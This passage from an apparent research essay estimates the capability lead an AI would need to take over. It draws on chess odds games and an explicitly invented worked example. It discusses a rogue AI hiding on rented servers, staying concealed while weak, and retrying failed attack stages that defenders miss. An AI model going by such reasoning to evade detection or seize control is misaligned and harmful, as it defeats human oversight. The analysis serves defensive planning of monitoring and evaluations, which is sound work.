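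Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit conflicts on an open battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and a stronger side that gets tired or distracted. The difference form also gives a side with no resources some chance of success, while the ratio form gives it none. An AI hiding on rented servers seems closer to the conflicts that suit the difference form. But that form can produce a deficit of thousands of points merely because both sides grew, which is hard to believe, so it probably shouldn't be used over such a wide range.

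The starting disadvantage may also be smaller than it looks. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy were as effective as a person and everyone else opposed them, the ratio form with m = 1 would put the copies roughly 400 to 520 points behind. With m = 3, the deficit would be three times as large. Nobody has data to estimate m for such a conflict.

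### What odds chess shows about starting from behind

Chess players have long offset differences in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. These games, called odds games, directly measure how much skill it takes to overcome a material disadvantage.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games to question the idea that a more intelligent AI would be sure to defeat humanity. Robert Miles had compared such a conflict to a grandmaster playing an amateur. titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100, against 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14, which gives titotal about one chance in a million on even terms. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, so the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points in this pairing. With Stockfish missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

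titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome, and that people might have such an advantage if they caught a rogue AI early. titotal also acknowledges that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side.

However, Stockfish was a poor test of how far skill can make up for missing pieces. It chooses moves as though its opponent will reply well, so in a position that is lost against good play, it has little basis for preferring one move to another. A reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* cites programs that model their opponents as strong but fallible, and that do far better than Stockfish when they start with fewer pieces.

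The best known are versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero that its developers tuned for odds games. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project. Draws count as half a win for each side.

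| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score | Leela's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 | 280 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 | 338 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | 130 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 | 195 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | 155 |
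| Queen, for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | −62 |

Nakamura was the world number two when he lost the knight-odds match, according to The Spectator Australia. Four years before Leela's match with Lenderman, another grandmaster had beaten the program Komodo 5–1 with the same handicap and time limit. Komodo performed 280 points below its opponent and Leela performed 280 above Lenderman, a swing of 560 points. Both programs were already far stronger than any human in ordinary chess, so much of the swing probably came from training for this kind of game, though the samples are small and the grandmasters differed. If AI attackers could also train to start from behind, tests of attackers without that training would overestimate the required margin.

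Time had a comparably large effect. After adjusting for the strength of its opponents, Leela Chess Zero performed about 600 points better at rook odds in blitz than in games lasting hours. In the queen-for-knight games, it performed over 100 points worse when its opponents got one more second a move, although their practice may explain part of this. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead. The value of the defenders' extra resources therefore depends on whether they have time to use them and have rehearsed doing so.

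### Whether the handicap is constant

Adding a starting disadvantage to the role handicap as one fixed number ignores that its value can change with skill, as it does in chess. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international-master level (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one matters little.

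Labelle fitted a curve to such data, in which the value of a pawn at rating R is

26.59 · exp(R/1020) points.

A pawn is then worth 71 points at a rating of 1000, 189 at 2000 and 414 at 2800. If contests between AI systems behave the same way, a resource advantage will be worth more to strong defenders than to weak ones, and measurements with today's models will underestimate its worth to later ones.

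But the curve also shows how this kind of extrapolation can fail. Adding up the pawns between two ratings gives the material the stronger player can give up and still break even. Kaufman values a rook at about four pawns in odds games, so a program rated 3550 should break even at rook odds against a player rated about 2040. In the Jerusalem games, Leela's performance rating without the rook was 2321, which is 280 points higher and well outside the statistical error. According to the curve, an infinitely strong program could break even at rook odds only against players rated up to about 2310. The curve summarized earlier matches reasonably well, but it did not account for programs trained specifically to play without a piece.

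Unlike players in odds chess, people may not know when a takeover attempt has begun. A commenter on titotal's post objects that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their advantage. Staying hidden is also a contest that evaluators can test, so it belongs in the calculation as an early stage. The AI's starting disadvantage in later stages then depends on how long it stays hidden.

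### Whether to extrapolate at all

AI developers and governments have to decide how long to give defenders early access to a new model and how closely to monitor AI systems. Even if they don't estimate the required margin, they rely on some assumption about how large a lead is dangerous. A calculation makes that assumption explicit and can show where people disagree. For example, two people's estimates might differ mainly because one expects defenders to notice half of all failed attacks and the other expects a tenth. An experiment could help settle that disagreement, whereas people might argue indefinitely about whether intelligence beats resources.

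A takeover arguably has no win rate, because win rates describe repeatable contests and a successful takeover would happen at most once. One could instead estimate win rates for the individual stages, which are repeatable, just as Carlsmith assigns probabilities to steps in an argument about an event that has never occurred. But the overall chance also depends on how the stages are correlated, and nobody will have observed the complete sequence. In the earlier example, changing the correlation alone moved the answer from 50% to 93.3%.

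These methods seem unable to provide a trustworthy probability of takeover and are better suited to comparing defences. For example, if the defender notices half of failed attacks instead of a tenth, the margin the attacker needs rises by 280 points at each stage. This holds whether the attacker's overall chance of success was high or low, as long as the retry model is roughly right.

A more serious difficulty is that the attacker will take the best route it can find, which may be one the evaluators didn't think to test. Sotala names biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and says that other dangerous capabilities no doubt exist. An opponent that trains against one particular defender may also find a weakness that no tournament has revealed, as happened in Go.

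The estimate is still useful as an upper limit on the margin an attacker needs. Untested routes can't raise that margin, because the attacker can ignore any that don't help. If the calculation for a tested route correctly gives a required gap of 20 index points, a lead of 20 points is dangerous, but a lead of 10 may be dangerous too, because an untested route might require less.

A long list of stages can also make takeover look harder than it is. Sotala agrees with critics that any one detailed takeover story is improbable because so many details have to be right, so he considers many separate stories, any of which would be enough. Similarly, an evaluator who multiplies ten probabilities along one path and leaves out the alternatives at each step will overstate the margin an attacker needs.

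### A full conversion from win counts to a required margin

The counts in this example are invented. Four AI attackers each play 100 contests against the same AI defender, which scores 150 on a general capability index like Epoch AI's. A contest is one stage of an attack, and the attacker wins if it reaches a stated goal within a day. Every attacker starts with an ordinary user's access to the network.

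| Attacker's lead on the index | Wins out of 100 | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | −252 |
| 5 | 30 | −147 |
| 10 | 43 | −49 |
| 15 | 57 | 49 |

A maximum-likelihood fit to all 400 contests gives a role handicap of 249 points (95% range 181 to 318) and a slope of 20 rating points per index point (range 13 to 27). These ranges assume the contests are independent.

In a separate test, one attacker wins 60 of 100 contests when it starts with a user's access and 36 of 100 when it starts with none. The starting disadvantage is therefore 170 points, with a range of 71 to 270. Suppose that the attack in question starts without access and that the disadvantage lasts through every stage. An attacker that needs a lead of D points at each stage then requires a capability gap of

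(D + 249 + 170) / 20.

The table applies this to several kinds of attack. The ranges come from Fieller's method, which gives the gaps consistent with the data when both the numerator and denominator of a fraction are uncertain. In every row but the first, the range extends further above the estimate than below it, because a slope slightly lower than the estimated one makes a large gap much larger. All rows except the last are for an even chance of overall success.

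| Attack | D | Required gap in index points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, ten attempts | −458 | −2 | −10 to 4 |
| One stage, one attempt | 0 | 21 | 15 to 30 |
| Ten stages, defenders notice a tenth of failures | 58 | 24 | 18 to 34 |
| Ten stages, one attempt at each | 458 | 44 | 34 to 64 |
| Ten stages, one attempt at each, 90% chance overall | 790 | 61 | 46 to 89 |

The second row also covers a ten-stage attack in which all the stages succeed or fail together. The difference between complete correlation and independence is therefore 23 index points, about the same as the effect of allowing retries after unnoticed failures. If the attacker could also choose among defenders as uneven as the twenty described earlier, and the choice were worth 537 points at every stage, the 44 points in the fourth row would fall to 17.

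More contests would narrow the range within each row but would not reduce the differences between rows. With four times as many contests of both kinds, the fourth row's range would shrink to roughly 38 to 52 points, but the choice between the third and fourth rows would still change the estimate by 20 points.

Most of these gaps are also well above the tested leads of 0 to 15 points. The estimate in the fourth row depends on attack ratings rising in a straight line up to a lead almost three times the largest tested. If they level off before that, no lead may be large enough. All the contests used the same defender, so the results apply only to defenders near 150 on the index unless attack and defence ratings rise at the same rate. The choice of a logistic curve also matters because the two rows with one attempt at each of ten stages depend on win rates above 90%.

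An evaluator could report from the fourth row that an attacker needs a lead of 34 to 64 index points over a defender at 150 for an even chance of success, assuming that the attack has ten independent stages, any failure ends it, the starting disadvantage stays at its measured size and attack ratings keep rising linearly. At the recent pace of 1.3 index points a month, that is about two to four years. If defenders instead notice only a tenth of failed attempts and the attacker can keep trying, the range is 18 to 34 points, or about one to two years.
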